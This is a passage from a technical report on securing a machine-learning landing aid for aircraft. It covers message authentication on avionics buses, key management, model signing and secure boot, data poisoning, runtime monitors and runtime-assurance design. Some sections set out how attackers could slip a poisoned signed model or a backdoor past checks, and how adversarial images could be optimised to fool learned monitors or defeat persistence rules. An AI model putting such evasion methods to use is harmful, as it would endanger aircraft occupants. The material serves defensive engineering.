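Both approaches can be tried on a compromised component that has legitimate access, here the landing aid's vision program.

| Attacker's move | Isolation and fixed paths | Continuing verification |
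|---|---|---|
| Write to the autopilot's memory | Stops it | Adds little |
| Use up another program's processor time | Stops it | Adds little |
| Change the vision program while it runs, then send false positions | Limits the damage to approved paths | May detect the changed code |
| Send false positions from a poisoned model that the manufacturer signed | Delivers them | Finds nothing wrong |
| Use a different unit on a shared bus to imitate the vision computer | Depends on the bus; the kernel can't see the sender | Detects it, if the attacker lacks the key |

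Isolation is useful because it keeps the attacker away from the radio altimeter's data, which the autopilot needs as an independent measure of height. But it can't stop a compromised program from sending a false position over an approved path. Message authentication can't either, since the program holds a valid key. The remaining defense is a check on the content itself, such as the height monitor.

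The case for going beyond the minimal subset is strongest for the wires between computers. Green Hills' mapping covers programs on a single processor, where the kernel can always identify the sending program, which it can't do on a shared bus. A reasonable design for the landing aid would isolate programs inside each computer, authenticate messages that cross a shared bus, and check message content wherever a false position could do serious harm. Repeated authentication between programs on one partitioned computer would add very little security, because an attacker who controls the sender has its key, and any other attacker is already blocked from using its path.

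### What authentication costs on three buses

The sender authenticates a message by calculating a short number, called a tag, from the message, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The counter makes a replayed message fail the check. Tags are commonly 128 bits long, and the number of words needed to send one depends on how many bits in each word can carry data.

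**ARINC 429.** A 32-bit word has 19 bits for data, so the tag needs 128/19, rounded up to 7 words. With the mandatory gap, each word occupies 36 bit times:

7 × 36 / 100,000 = 2.52 milliseconds

Each MIL-STD-1553 word carries 16 data bits and takes 20 microseconds to send, so the 8-word tag adds 160 microseconds. This assumes that the designers append the tag to an existing message, which can hold at most 32 data words.

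On a 100 megabit-per-second AFDX link, the tag adds 128 bits to a message and 1.28 microseconds to its transmission time. Each switch adds another 1.28 microseconds because it forwards the longer message over another link.

The table shows what this means for a landing aid that sends 20 authenticated messages a second.

| Bus | Time per tag | Share of bus capacity |
|---|---|---|
| ARINC 429, 12.5 kbit/s | 20.2 ms | 40% |
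| ARINC 429, 100 kbit/s | 2.52 ms | 5% |
| MIL-STD-1553, 1 Mbit/s | 0.16 ms | 0.3% |
| AFDX, 100 Mbit/s | 0.0013 ms | 0.003% |

The fast ARINC 429 bus has enough capacity for authentication tags, although a position that fits in three words would need seven more for its tag. The slow version would lose two-fifths of its capacity to one sender's tags. Older receivers can ignore words whose labels they don't recognise, so an airline could add authentication without replacing every display at once, but the unmodified displays would gain no protection.

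Designers can also shorten the tag. Two words hold 38 bits and take 0.72 milliseconds. An attacker who guesses 20 times a second would need an average of

2³⁸ / 20 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 436 years, for one success. A one-word tag of 19 bits would fall in about seven hours. Even then, post-processing may discard a single false position, and a receiver that counts failed checks would have raised the alarm long before. The two-word tag looks like a sensible compromise for this bus, provided that the authority accepts the reasoning.

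### Managing the keys

Transmission time is easy to calculate, but the figures leave out the processing time for each tag and the counter bits a receiver may need to stay in step. They also leave out key management, which is probably the larger burden because somebody has to create, load, securely store and replace the keys for as long as the aircraft flies.

With a shared secret key, any unit that can check an authentication tag can also make one. This is tolerable on an ARINC 429 wire, where only one unit can transmit. On MIL-STD-1553 or CAN, a compromised display could use its key to imitate the vision computer. Giving every receiver a separate key prevents that, but the sender must then produce a tag for each. For 20 receivers on fast ARINC 429, sending the tags alone would take 50.4 milliseconds, longer than the interval between messages.

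Digital signatures avoid the problem because receivers hold only a public key, which can check a signature but not make one. A typical 512-bit signature takes 27 ARINC 429 words, or 9.7 milliseconds, to send and requires much more computation than a tag. Quantum computers could also break today's signature methods during an aircraft's long service life, and Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that defence organisations are already planning for this. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main replacement standard, is 2,420 bytes and would take more than a third of a second to send on the same bus.

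Protecting messages with cryptographic keys complicates maintenance. If a vision computer fails at a remote airport, a technician may have to install a spare overnight. If every aircraft uses the same key, the spare works immediately, but someone who extracts the key from a second-hand unit can forge messages across the fleet. Separate keys limit the damage to one aircraft, but an airline with 300 aircraft and 40 protected links on each would have 12,000 keys to track, and the technician would need a secure way to load the right ones.

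Alternatively, the units could identify each other with certificates at power-up and agree on new keys. Message counters could then restart safely each time. If the keys stayed the same, the counters would have to survive every loss of power, or old messages could become valid again. But certificates expire, and checking the date requires a trustworthy clock. The designers should avoid any expiry that could disable the aid in flight. If keys don't match on the ground, the aircraft may still be able to depart with the aid switched off, provided the airline's approved minimum equipment list allows it.

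### US defence guidance

The Pentagon has the most extensive programme for extending zero trust beyond office networks, but its detailed guidance does not cover the systems inside an aircraft. The guidance, issued in November 2025, contains 105 activities and outcomes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology*. It covers the electrical supply to a weapon system, for example, but not the targeting system inside. The Pentagon has promised separate guidance for these internal systems.

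Two of the document's points are still useful for civil avionics. It says owners may remove an activity that doesn't apply if they document and justify the decision, and a landing-aid team could treat the seven tenets the same way. It also warns that isolation from outside networks can create a false sense of security, since people still bring in software, storage media and temporary connections.

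CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published jointly with four other US departments and agencies, calls blanket use of office zero-trust methods on operational technology "neither reasonable nor feasible". It cites old equipment, poor logging and the need for near-constant availability. In October 2026 the National Security Agency issued advice for defence systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* found no deadline in the announcement. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports the agency's warning that adding AI to such equipment introduces new attack surfaces.

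The Pentagon's target dates for zero trust in weapon systems have changed. Its 2027 deadline covers office networks, and Federal News Network reports that it excludes platforms such as aircraft, though officials wanted it to include their supporting computers. Breaking Defense's *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems* reported a proposed date of 2035 for the weapons themselves. Slides by Resnick (2025), then the head of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, proposed 2030 for a basic level in operational technology and 2033 for an advanced one. In December 2026, UA.News reported 2030 as the target for *beginning* to introduce zero trust in both operational technology and weapon systems. That target is compatible with finishing in 2035, but it doesn't commit the Pentagon to having zero-trust networks in military aircraft by 2030.

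Engineers are still working out what such a requirement would mean. *Carnegie Mellon research hub considers zero trust implementation needs for weapon systems* (Friedman, 2025) reports that an Air Force office asked the Software Engineering Institute in late 2024 to explore how the principles would apply. The institute's researchers told AFCEA that they hope to release a questionnaire on the trade-offs. None of these programmes binds the maker of a civil landing aid.

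### What is in use and what is still proposed

Aircraft already use several of the mechanisms described here, mostly under other names. These include partitions, fixed communication tables and AFDX traffic limits, which engineers introduced mainly for safety. Signed software is common in military embedded computers.

Work that starts from zero trust is much less mature. In June 2026, *A Review of Zero Trust Architecture* described the approach as still preliminary in aviation. It cites one experiment in which zero-trust design patterns made a simulated drone-surveillance system more resistant to attack. It also describes DistriTrust, a research algorithm that divides each decision among several decision points, which could reduce the danger if one is compromised. Neither the experiment nor the algorithm shows that zero trust would meet an airliner's timing and certification requirements.

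Per-message authentication on older avionics buses is only a proposal for most aircraft, and no airliner is publicly known to use it on all its ARINC 429 links. Continuous re-verification of every onboard component, with access rules that adapt in flight, is even further from use.

The FAA's zero-trust programme covers ground infrastructure. *"Zero Trust" Strengthens Aviation Cybersecurity*, from MITRE, describes a plan to modernise communications at more than 4,000 locations, including air traffic control facilities and remote sites that supply radar, weather and navigation-aid data. MITRE, which runs the FAA's research centre, recommended the approach and is helping to write the requirements. The new network could protect a message to controllers that an ILS transmitter has failed, but it would not authenticate the transmitter's radio beam, so an aircraft could still receive a false ILS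 signal.

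## Establishing that the approved model is the one running

An authentication tag identifies the unit that sent a position, but a vision computer with a valid key may still be running the wrong model. To rule this out, the landing aid's developers need a chain of custody, a record that tracks the model from the survey images to the processor, with a check at each transfer.

### Hashes and signatures

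A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, and changing one weight in the model changes about half of them. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

The checksums in avionics are usually cyclic redundancy checks. Their arithmetic is so simple that an attacker can alter a file at will and then choose four bytes that restore its original 32-bit checksum. In a model with ten million 8-bit weights, those bytes replace only four weights. Storing the checksum out of the attacker's reach doesn't help, because the altered file still matches it.

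A matching hash shows only that a file is identical to some reference, so the reference needs protection too. To protect it, the manufacturer digitally signs the hash with a private key, and the aircraft checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key released exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is the latest version or suits this aircraft, unless the signed data include a version number and a list of aircraft types.

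### From the survey flight to the trained model

The developers can hash each image together with its label, list the hashes and then hash the list. For a million images the list takes up 32 megabytes, and its 32-byte hash identifies the entire dataset. EASA expects applicants to trace every dataset back to its source through steps that someone else can repeat, and to keep the collected data, the final datasets and the tools that transformed them under configuration control. If a contractor changes one label, the dataset's hash changes and the edit log should show who did it. But hashing can't reveal errors that were already in the data. If the reference receiver had the wrong antenna height, every image would still match its hash.

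A training job should be able to read only one approved dataset and write only one set of weights, and people who edit labels should have no account on the training machines. EASA notes that a company's own design and production processes can create security risks. EU information security rules for approved design and production organisations have applied since October 2025.

Pre-trained networks are harder to trace. EASA asks applicants to assess whether a reused model's purpose, operational design domain, performance and documentation suit the new application. Tampering isn't on that list, so developers have to cover it under the security objective IS-01. They can record the hash of the network they downloaded, which guards against a later swap but doesn't show whether the download was already malicious. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) advises software projects to refuse binary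 files that reviewers can't read, but a file of weights is always unreadable in this sense.

The last document from training is the build record, which the build system signs. It lists the hashes of the dataset, starting weights, training code and finished model, along with the versions of the tools. Such records proved useful in December 2024, when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. They planted malicious code in a cache that the build process used, and the project's genuine release process published the result. PyPI, which runs the main public store of Python software, could tell from the records that the code had entered through the source files or the build. The attackers made a second set of releases with an old access token that nobody had revoked, and the lack of build records revealed that these releases were illegitimate.

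### Converting the model without changing it

Converting the trained model for the aircraft's processor can change the model's results even if nobody tampers with it. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 a second time has no effect either, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. A compiler that reorders a network's additions can change the network's output in the same way. Some processors also combine a multiplication and an addition in one instruction and round once instead of twice, which can change the result too.

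How much difference is acceptable? Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a definition and a test. An implementation preserves the model's semantics if it still meets every accuracy requirement that the trained model met. For each measure of accuracy, the designer sets a limit *R*. Engineers then calculate a margin ε, the largest difference between the trained and onboard outputs that can't break the limit. The calculation is easy for the mean absolute error (MAE). If no onboard output differs from the trained model's by more than ε, then

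MAE(onboard) ≤ MAE(trained) + ε

so the onboard model is within the limit if ε ≤ *R* − MAE(trained).

Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. On 4,288 test samples, the trained model had a mean absolute error of 0.053 on its own output scale. The limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. Another measure, the share of variation that the model explains, left only 0.008, so this became the margin for the whole model. They then ran the network with different number formats:

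| Number format | Largest difference from trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer precision bits (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

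The reduced formats ran on an Intel server. A second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, gave similar results. Its 32-bit code on the avionics processor was almost exact, and its 12-bit and 10-bit versions failed. Both networks are small and neither processes images, so the results don't show which formats would suit the landing aid. But they suggest that a team planning to compress its weights to 8 bits should run this test early.

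Valot and colleagues measured the differences on test samples and acknowledge that a proof would need further work. A saboteur on the build machine could therefore evade the check with a backdoor that leaves the output on every ordinary test image unchanged. Even without a backdoor, if the landing aid's margin were 0.4 metres, an attacker could add a constant error of almost that size and still pass.

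Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) removed this room in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* by requiring the onboard outputs to match the trained model's bit for bit. They tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on the whole test set. The ninth used the combined multiply-and-add instruction, and a strict compiler setting fixed the mismatch. This is encouraging for a small network on an ordinary processor, but an exact match would probably be harder to achieve for a large vision network on a specialised chip.

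Identical outputs on test images don't prove that the weights are identical. The developers should convert the model twice, on separately managed machines, and compare the hashes of the two files. Manual steps need a separate review, because a mistake in one would be repeated on both machines and the hashes would still match. In the 2025 work, the researchers had to adjust the exported models before the code generators would accept them. They also rebuilt the weight estimator by hand because no generator they considered supported its main operation.

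### What the signature has to cover

Signing the weights alone would leave easy targets. Suppose the landing aid calculates height from the angle at which the touchdown point appears below the horizontal, and its configuration stores the camera's mounting angle. If someone changes that angle by 1.15°, the height at a distance of 500 metres is wrong by

500 × tan 1.15° ≈ 10 m

although every weight is intact. A changed scaling constant or a different preprocessing program could do similar damage.

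The manufacturer should therefore sign a manifest listing the hashes of everything that affects the output: the weights, the preprocessing and post-processing programs, their constants, and the partition's configuration. The manifest also prevents someone from combining approved parts that don't belong together. Storing the weights apart from the code, as Valot and colleagues do, is still useful because it lets developers retrain the model without changing the program. The manifest then specifies which programs can use each set of weights.

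The mounting angle differs slightly between aircraft, so the manufacturer can't put one value in a manifest for the whole fleet. One solution is to let the installer sign the measured angle with a different key, while the manifest sets the permitted range. If the range is 0.2° either side of the design value, a dishonest installer can shift the height at 500 metres by at most about 1.7 metres from its design value, which is well below 10 metres.

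### Delivery to the aircraft

Once the signed files leave the manufacturer's control, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Software Cybersecurity Recommendations* (2022) call for a signature check when an airline receives them and another just before loading. There are two common ways to apply the signature. Under ARINC 835, the manufacturer signs the software part, and the signature stays with it all the way to the aircraft. Under ARINC 827, the sender signs a package, or "crate", around the part. If the airline unpacks the crate for storage, the check before loading can't be done, so the association says the crate must stay complete until then. In December 2025, ARINC updated its signing advice in *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* and published *Aircraft Ground System Software Distribution and Reception*.

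The FAA's *Software Management During Aircraft Maintenance* (2023) is the current US guidance for airlines and repair shops. The FAA's 2022 draft treats aircraft software much like any other part, with an inspection on arrival and an entry in the maintenance record. Only authorised people should load it, and they should verify the aircraft's configuration afterwards. The draft warns against assuming that a preloaded spare part has the right software, because nobody can be sure which aircraft will receive it.

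The loading device is a weak point. An expert quoted in Aviation Week's *Safety Measures To Secure Field-Loadable Software* warns that people also use some of these devices for everyday tasks, which exposes the devices to attack. Newer loaders are better protected. Aerospace Innovations describes a Teledyne model that checks signatures when it imports a file and again before loading it. But the Aerospace Industries Association set no exact compliance dates for replacing the old loaders. The landing aid's computer should therefore check the signature itself, even if the loader has already checked it.

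A certificate links a public key to its owner, and the issuer can revoke it if a thief obtains the private key. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a secure loader should not store or load a part whose certificate has been revoked. The loader therefore needs a recent list of revoked certificates, and the airline decides how old that list may be. A one-day limit could stop a legitimate repair at a remote airport, while a three-month limit would give a thief that long to use a stolen key.

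### Secure start-up and attestation

A signature check gives no protection if an attacker can replace the program that performs it. Designers prevent this with a hardware root of trust, a small piece of code and a public key (or its hash) that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. This code runs first when the power comes on and checks the signature of the next program, the boot loader. The boot loader checks the operating system, which checks the vision programs, their configuration and the weights. Each program starts only if its check succeeds. This sequence is called secure start-up, or secure boot.

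The checks take little time. If the processor can hash 100 megabytes a second (an assumed figure), hashing ten megabytes of weights takes a tenth of a second. Secure start-up can't detect a change made in memory afterwards, but the computer can repeat the hash in flight. If it spent one millisecond of each 100-millisecond schedule on hashing, it would check all the weights every ten seconds.

Remote attestation lets another computer check what the vision computer is running. The vision computer replies with the hashes it recorded at start-up, signed with a key held in its hardware. The reply includes a random number from the request, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded reply. An ordinary configuration report is much weaker evidence, because a malicious program can report whatever part number the maintenance crew expects.

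| Check | What a pass shows about the weights, preprocessing code and configuration | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | They match the reference copies | Someone forged the references |
| Signed manifest | A key holder released this combination | Poisoned weights, a preprocessing bug or a wrong constant |
| Secure start-up | The computer started with this combination | A later change in memory |
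| Remote attestation | A particular computer reports that it loaded this combination | A change since start-up, or harmful content in the approved files |

### A model update

Suppose that version 2 of the landing aid adds narrower runways. Its network expects pixel values between −1 and 1, where version 1 used 0 to 1. New weights with old preprocessing would run without any error message and produce wrong heights, so the two must change together. Once the authority has approved the change, the update goes through these handovers:

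| Handover | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data team to training team | Dataset hash matches the approved version | Don't train; find the edit |
| Training to conversion | Weights match the build record | Stop and investigate |
| Conversion to release | Outputs agree with the trained model; two builds have the same hash | Don't sign |
| Manufacturer to airline | Signature, certificate, version and aircraft type | Reject the file; the fleet keeps version 1 |
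| Airline server to data loader | Signature and certificate again | Don't store the file |
| Data loader to vision computer | Signed manifest and the hash of every part | Refuse to load; keep version 1 |
| Storage to processor, at start-up | Every part matches the manifest | Start version 1 if it is still allowed; otherwise disable the aid |
| Vision computer to maintenance system | Signed report lists version 2 | Keep the aid off until a technician finds the cause |

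Refusing to load is the easiest response to justify, since it happens on the ground and leaves a working system in place. It requires enough storage for two complete versions. The computer writes the new version into the spare area and switches over only after every check has passed, so a power cut halfway through leaves the old version intact.

Going back to the previous version carries more risk. If version 2 corrects a dangerous flaw, an attacker could damage one byte of version 2 to make the aircraft return to version 1. Designers can block this with a hardware counter that holds the lowest acceptable version number and can only go up. After version 2 has started successfully, the counter moves to 2, and any later failure disables the aid. But if version 2 has its own fault, the airline can't return to version 1, and the manufacturer would have to release the old model again as version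 3.

The computer should never change model versions in flight. If it restarts during an approach and a check fails, it should disable the aid rather than load an older version, because the crew planned the approach around the abilities of version 2. An older model that can't handle narrow runways could give them a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

A technician may also replace the whole vision computer with a spare that still contains version 1. The old model's signature is valid and the spare starts normally, so only the check of the reported configuration after installation would reveal it.

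### When the approved model is itself harmful

A poisoned model can pass every check in the update, because a valid signature shows only that an authorised party released the model, not that its training data were clean. In an equivalent attack on conventional software in May 2026, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, attackers released 84 malicious versions of 42 web-development packages through TanStack's own release system, with valid records of origin.

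One possible response is to retrain the model on a second machine, which may reproduce the weights exactly if the developers fix the random numbers, the order of the images and the order of the arithmetic. A difference in the hashes would then suggest that someone tampered with one of the training runs. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible, but links this to stable performance, which is a looser requirement than identical weights. Checking for identical weights requires a second training run and may slow the arithmetic. It will not reveal poisoned images, because the second model will learn the same false heights from them.

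A fully independent team, with its own survey flights, labels and starting network, avoids that problem but costs far more. The two models' weights will differ, so the teams have to compare outputs. They would notice a constant height error, but a backdoor would stay hidden unless the comparison images contained the trigger. Running both models in flight could expose the backdoor at the moment of attack, if the aircraft has enough spare computing power.

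A **dataset audit** costs reviewers' time. If an attacker has altered a fraction *p* of the images, a random sample of *n* images misses all of them with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditors need roughly

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

If 1,000 images in a million are bad, reviewers need to check about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad image, which takes 50 hours at one minute each. If only 100 are bad, they need to check about 30,000, which takes 500 hours. These estimates assume that reviewers recognise a bad image, which they might not if the trigger looks like ordinary runway lighting. Automatic searches for small groups of similar images can narrow the work, and tests for hidden backdoors can supplement the review. Neither reviewers nor searches will find a wrong antenna height from the images.

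**Separation of duties** prevents any one person from taking a model from raw data to signature. The person who edits labels can't approve the dataset, the person who trains the model can't sign it, and signing takes two people. This addresses "the corrupted or careless insider" (Fleischman, 2008, *Handbook for Networked Local Area Networks in Aircraft*). It requires more staff and time, which is hard on a supplier with few machine-learning engineers. It would have done little against the Ultralytics attack, in which the malicious code entered through the build cache.

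There seem to be no published costs for any of these measures on an avionics model, but their relative cost is fairly clear. Separation of duties and a repeated training run are affordable for both versions of the landing aid. For the autopilot version, the next expense should be a second, independent position reference on some of the survey flights. This costs much less than a new flight campaign and can reveal the wrong antenna height, which separation of duties, a repeated training run and an audit of the images could all miss.

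## Checking the model's inputs and limiting its outputs in flight

Signatures can confirm that the landing aid runs the approved model, and an authentication tag can confirm that an image came from the aircraft's own camera, but neither shows whether the scene was genuine. A working camera accurately records a false runway painted in a field, just as a working ILS receiver accurately reports a false signal. The onboard system therefore has to check whether each input is plausible as well as where it came from, and limit the damage when it fails to detect a false position.

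### Age, range and a second sensor

The vision computer first checks each image's tag, which costs little time on a fast bus, and then its age. A message counter exposes a repeated or missing image but not a delay. Suppose an attacker on the video link holds back every image by one second. The counter still rises by one each time, but the aircraft has sunk 3.7 metres since the camera took the picture, so the aid overstates its height by that much. The camera must therefore add an authenticated time stamp, and the two units need a common clock. With an age limit of 150 milliseconds, a delay gains the attacker only about half a metre. (This limit and the others in this section are illustrative.)

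Range and rate checks come next. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) gives the example of a compass heading above 360 degrees, which software should mark as invalid. Rate checks reject impossible jumps. On a three-degree approach, the aircraft's height falls by less than 0.2 metres between images, so a sudden change of 10 metres is easy to catch. A rate check can miss an attacker who adds only 5 centimetres per image. After ten seconds the error reaches 10 metres, but the aircraft appears to have descended at 2.7 metres per second instead of 3.7.

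A slow drift like this shows up only in comparison with another sensor, such as the radio altimeter. Suppose the difference between the two heights is normally distributed in normal use, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. A limit of 3.9 standard deviations, or just under 6 metres, gives one false alarm in 10,000 images. A 10-metre error would go undetected in about 0.3% of images. An error below the limit may go unnoticed, so the rest of the design has to be safe when the height is wrong by 6 metres.

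The radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, whereas the aid estimates height above the runway. Over a valley, the two heights differ even when both are correct. Worse, where the ground lies 10 metres below the runway, an estimate that is 10 metres too high matches the altimeter reading. The monitor therefore needs a surveyed ground profile for each approach, or the airline must restrict the aid to runways with level ground in front of them. The altimeter also does not measure sideways position, so a false runway parallel to the real one would pass this check.

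### Images outside the operational design domain

A genuine, timely image may still show something the model never learned to handle, such as a runway under snow. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that draws a box around the runway:

- **Operational design domain (ODD):** compares flight conditions with the written specification. This monitor used position and attitude from other sensors to check that the aircraft was inside a permitted approach cone.
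- **Out of distribution (OOD):** compares the image with the training images. It measured brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges, and rejected extremes.
- **Out of model scope (OMS):** looks for signs of error inside the network. It recorded the internal values that accompanied correct detections and rejected images that produced values outside those ranges.

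They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
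| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected two in five images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41%. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they consider the loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

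The OOD monitor was much better at spotting badly damaged images. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected every image. The OMS monitor caught about one error in 17, perhaps because it depends on the network and the noise disrupts both. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the OOD monitor caught only about one error in six.

An ODD monitor also needs a good definition of the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the model. *LARD 2.0* reports that research on vision-based landing seldom describes its domain in detail. When Dario and colleagues wrote down a domain definition and compared it with the original LARD training set, only 64% of the 12,212 images fell inside the approach cone.

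### Attacks that avoid the monitors

Dario and colleagues did not test an attack. They class adversarial images as errors that resemble ordinary training data, so only the OMS monitor has a good chance of catching them. A change of one grey level per pixel barely affects an image's brightness or saturation. Much other work on certifying machine learning also concentrates on accidental faults. For example, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists resilience among seven main challenges but excludes cybersecurity.

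The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a monitor. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, warn that a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence when someone has altered its input. Many OOD monitors are also learned models. An attacker who owns a copy of both can search for an image that maximises

height error − λ × alarm score

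where λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding an alarm. The collision-avoidance attacks by Kashyap and colleagues, described earlier, already searched for changes that raised no alarm. Adding a second network makes the search harder, but the attacker can still carry it out on the ground with the same tools.

A check based on the runway's known shape is harder to fool in this way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite receivers use to find a faulty satellite. A neural network locates the runway's four corners and estimates the uncertainty of each. Software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit those corners, calculates where the real corners would appear from there, and compares them with the network's estimates. It raises an alarm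 if no possible position fits. In a test with artificial errors that put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, the check clearly separated the false results from the normal ones.

The four corners provide eight coordinates, but determining position and attitude uses six, so only two are left for detecting errors. If an attack moves all four corners to where they would appear from 10 metres higher, a false position fits them perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A painted runway of the right dimensions would pass for the same reason. An attacker could also try to make the network report greater uncertainty, so that the check tolerates larger differences.

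### False alarms and persistence

A monitor with one false alarm in 10,000 images sounds reliable. But at 20 images a second, a three-minute approach contains 3,600 images. If errors in different images are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

A pilot who flew ten approaches a week would get about three false alarms in that time and would probably never face a real attack. For false alarms to affect only one approach in 1,000, the monitor could produce no more than one in 3.6 million images, so the height limit would have to rise from just under 6 metres to nearly 8. This calculation also assumes that extremely rare errors follow the normal distribution, which would take a huge amount of flight data to confirm.

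Designers usually add a persistence rule instead, like the earlier one for corrupted messages, which waits for three failures in a row. Here it would give a false alarm on about

3,600 × (1/10,000)³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

of approaches. An attacker can get round this particular rule by falsifying two images and leaving the third alone. Counting three failures among the last five images closes that gap, provided post-processing takes the median of the same five estimates. Two false values cannot pull the median outside the range of the three genuine ones.

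However, the same patch of glare or bump in the ground affects many successive images, so the images are not independent. Suppose a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image. Alarms then come in bursts that average ten images. At the same overall rate of false alarms, an approach has an average of 0.036 bursts, so the chance of any alarm falls from 30% to about 3.5%. But 81% of bursts last at least three images, so requiring three alarms in a row lowers the chance only to 2.9%, which is millions of times the figure calculated for independent images.

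To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 approaches, the system would have to wait for 35 failures in a row. That takes about 1.7 seconds, during which the aircraft sinks about 6 metres. The autopilot can ignore each suspect estimate immediately and steer on inertial data while it waits, but if a false height has already steepened the descent, the aircraft continues on that steeper path. The team should use recorded flights to measure how long false alarms last before choosing a rule.

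### Output limits and runtime assurance

Limiting the model's authority makes this delay less dangerous. If the autopilot never lets the landing aid change the aircraft's rate of descent by more than 1 metre per second, a 10-metre height error takes at least ten seconds to bring the aircraft 10 metres below its path. The limit also prevents the aid from making large corrections when they are needed, so the autopilot has to counter gusts using its inertial sensors.

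The final layer switches to a simpler function, a pattern called runtime assurance. It lets an aircraft use a function that its developers cannot fully verify, as long as verified parts supervise it. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the pattern to the "simplex architecture" of 1998. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, in which the backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Landing is a harder case because the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, so being close to it cannot trigger the switch.

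F3269 calls the unverified function the complex function and surrounds it with four verified parts. In the autopilot version of the landing aid, they would do the following:

- The **input manager** checks the age, range and consistency of data before the other verified parts use them.
- The **safety monitor** compares the aid's output with the radio altimeter and watches the aircraft's path.
- The **switch** passes on guidance from exactly one source at a time.
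- The **recovery function** flies a go-around without using the camera.

Designers set two boundaries. The outer one, the predefined bounds, marks the limit of safe behaviour. The inner one, the trigger threshold, leaves room to recover. The complex function remains in control while the system stays inside the threshold. When the system crosses it, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch gives that function control. The monitor may later return control to the complex function, but only if its behaviour becomes acceptable again. If the aircraft or the output still crosses the outer bounds, the runtime-assurance system has failed.

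Take an outer bound of 10 metres below the correct path, for an aircraft still more than 30 metres up. In the worst case, a false height just under the monitor's limit has already put the aircraft 6 metres low when the error grows. If detection and switching take two seconds and the go-around needs another 2 metres to stop the extra descent, the total is

6 + (1 × 2) + 2 = 10 metres

The design only just meets its bound. If the autopilot let the aid add 3 metres per second to the descent, the total would be 14 metres and the design would fail. Closer to the ground, a 10-metre bound gives no protection, so the bound has to shrink as the aircraft descends. F3269 allows bounds that change but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

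ASTM also advises designers to prevent frequent switching between functions. For the landing aid, the simplest rule is never to return control to the camera on the same approach. This occasionally causes an unnecessary go-around, but it prevents an attacker from making the autopilot alternate between two sources near the ground.

The aid may operate only where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If the altimeter comparison doesn't work over a valley and no other monitor does, the autopilot must not use the aid there. ASTM wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft but considers the practice potentially useful for parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to compensate for a poor complex function.

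According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the verified parts need the assurance level that the function itself would require. For the autopilot version, that is DAL A. Fenn and colleagues explain that current practice could then allow DAL C for the complex function, if the design has not already taken credit for the same reduction elsewhere. But the monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the model under all operating conditions, and they doubt this is feasible for machine learning. The monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed half the errors, far too many to justify this reduction. Checking height against an altimeter is more promising, but it covers only one of the aid's outputs.

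### The landing aid's access policy

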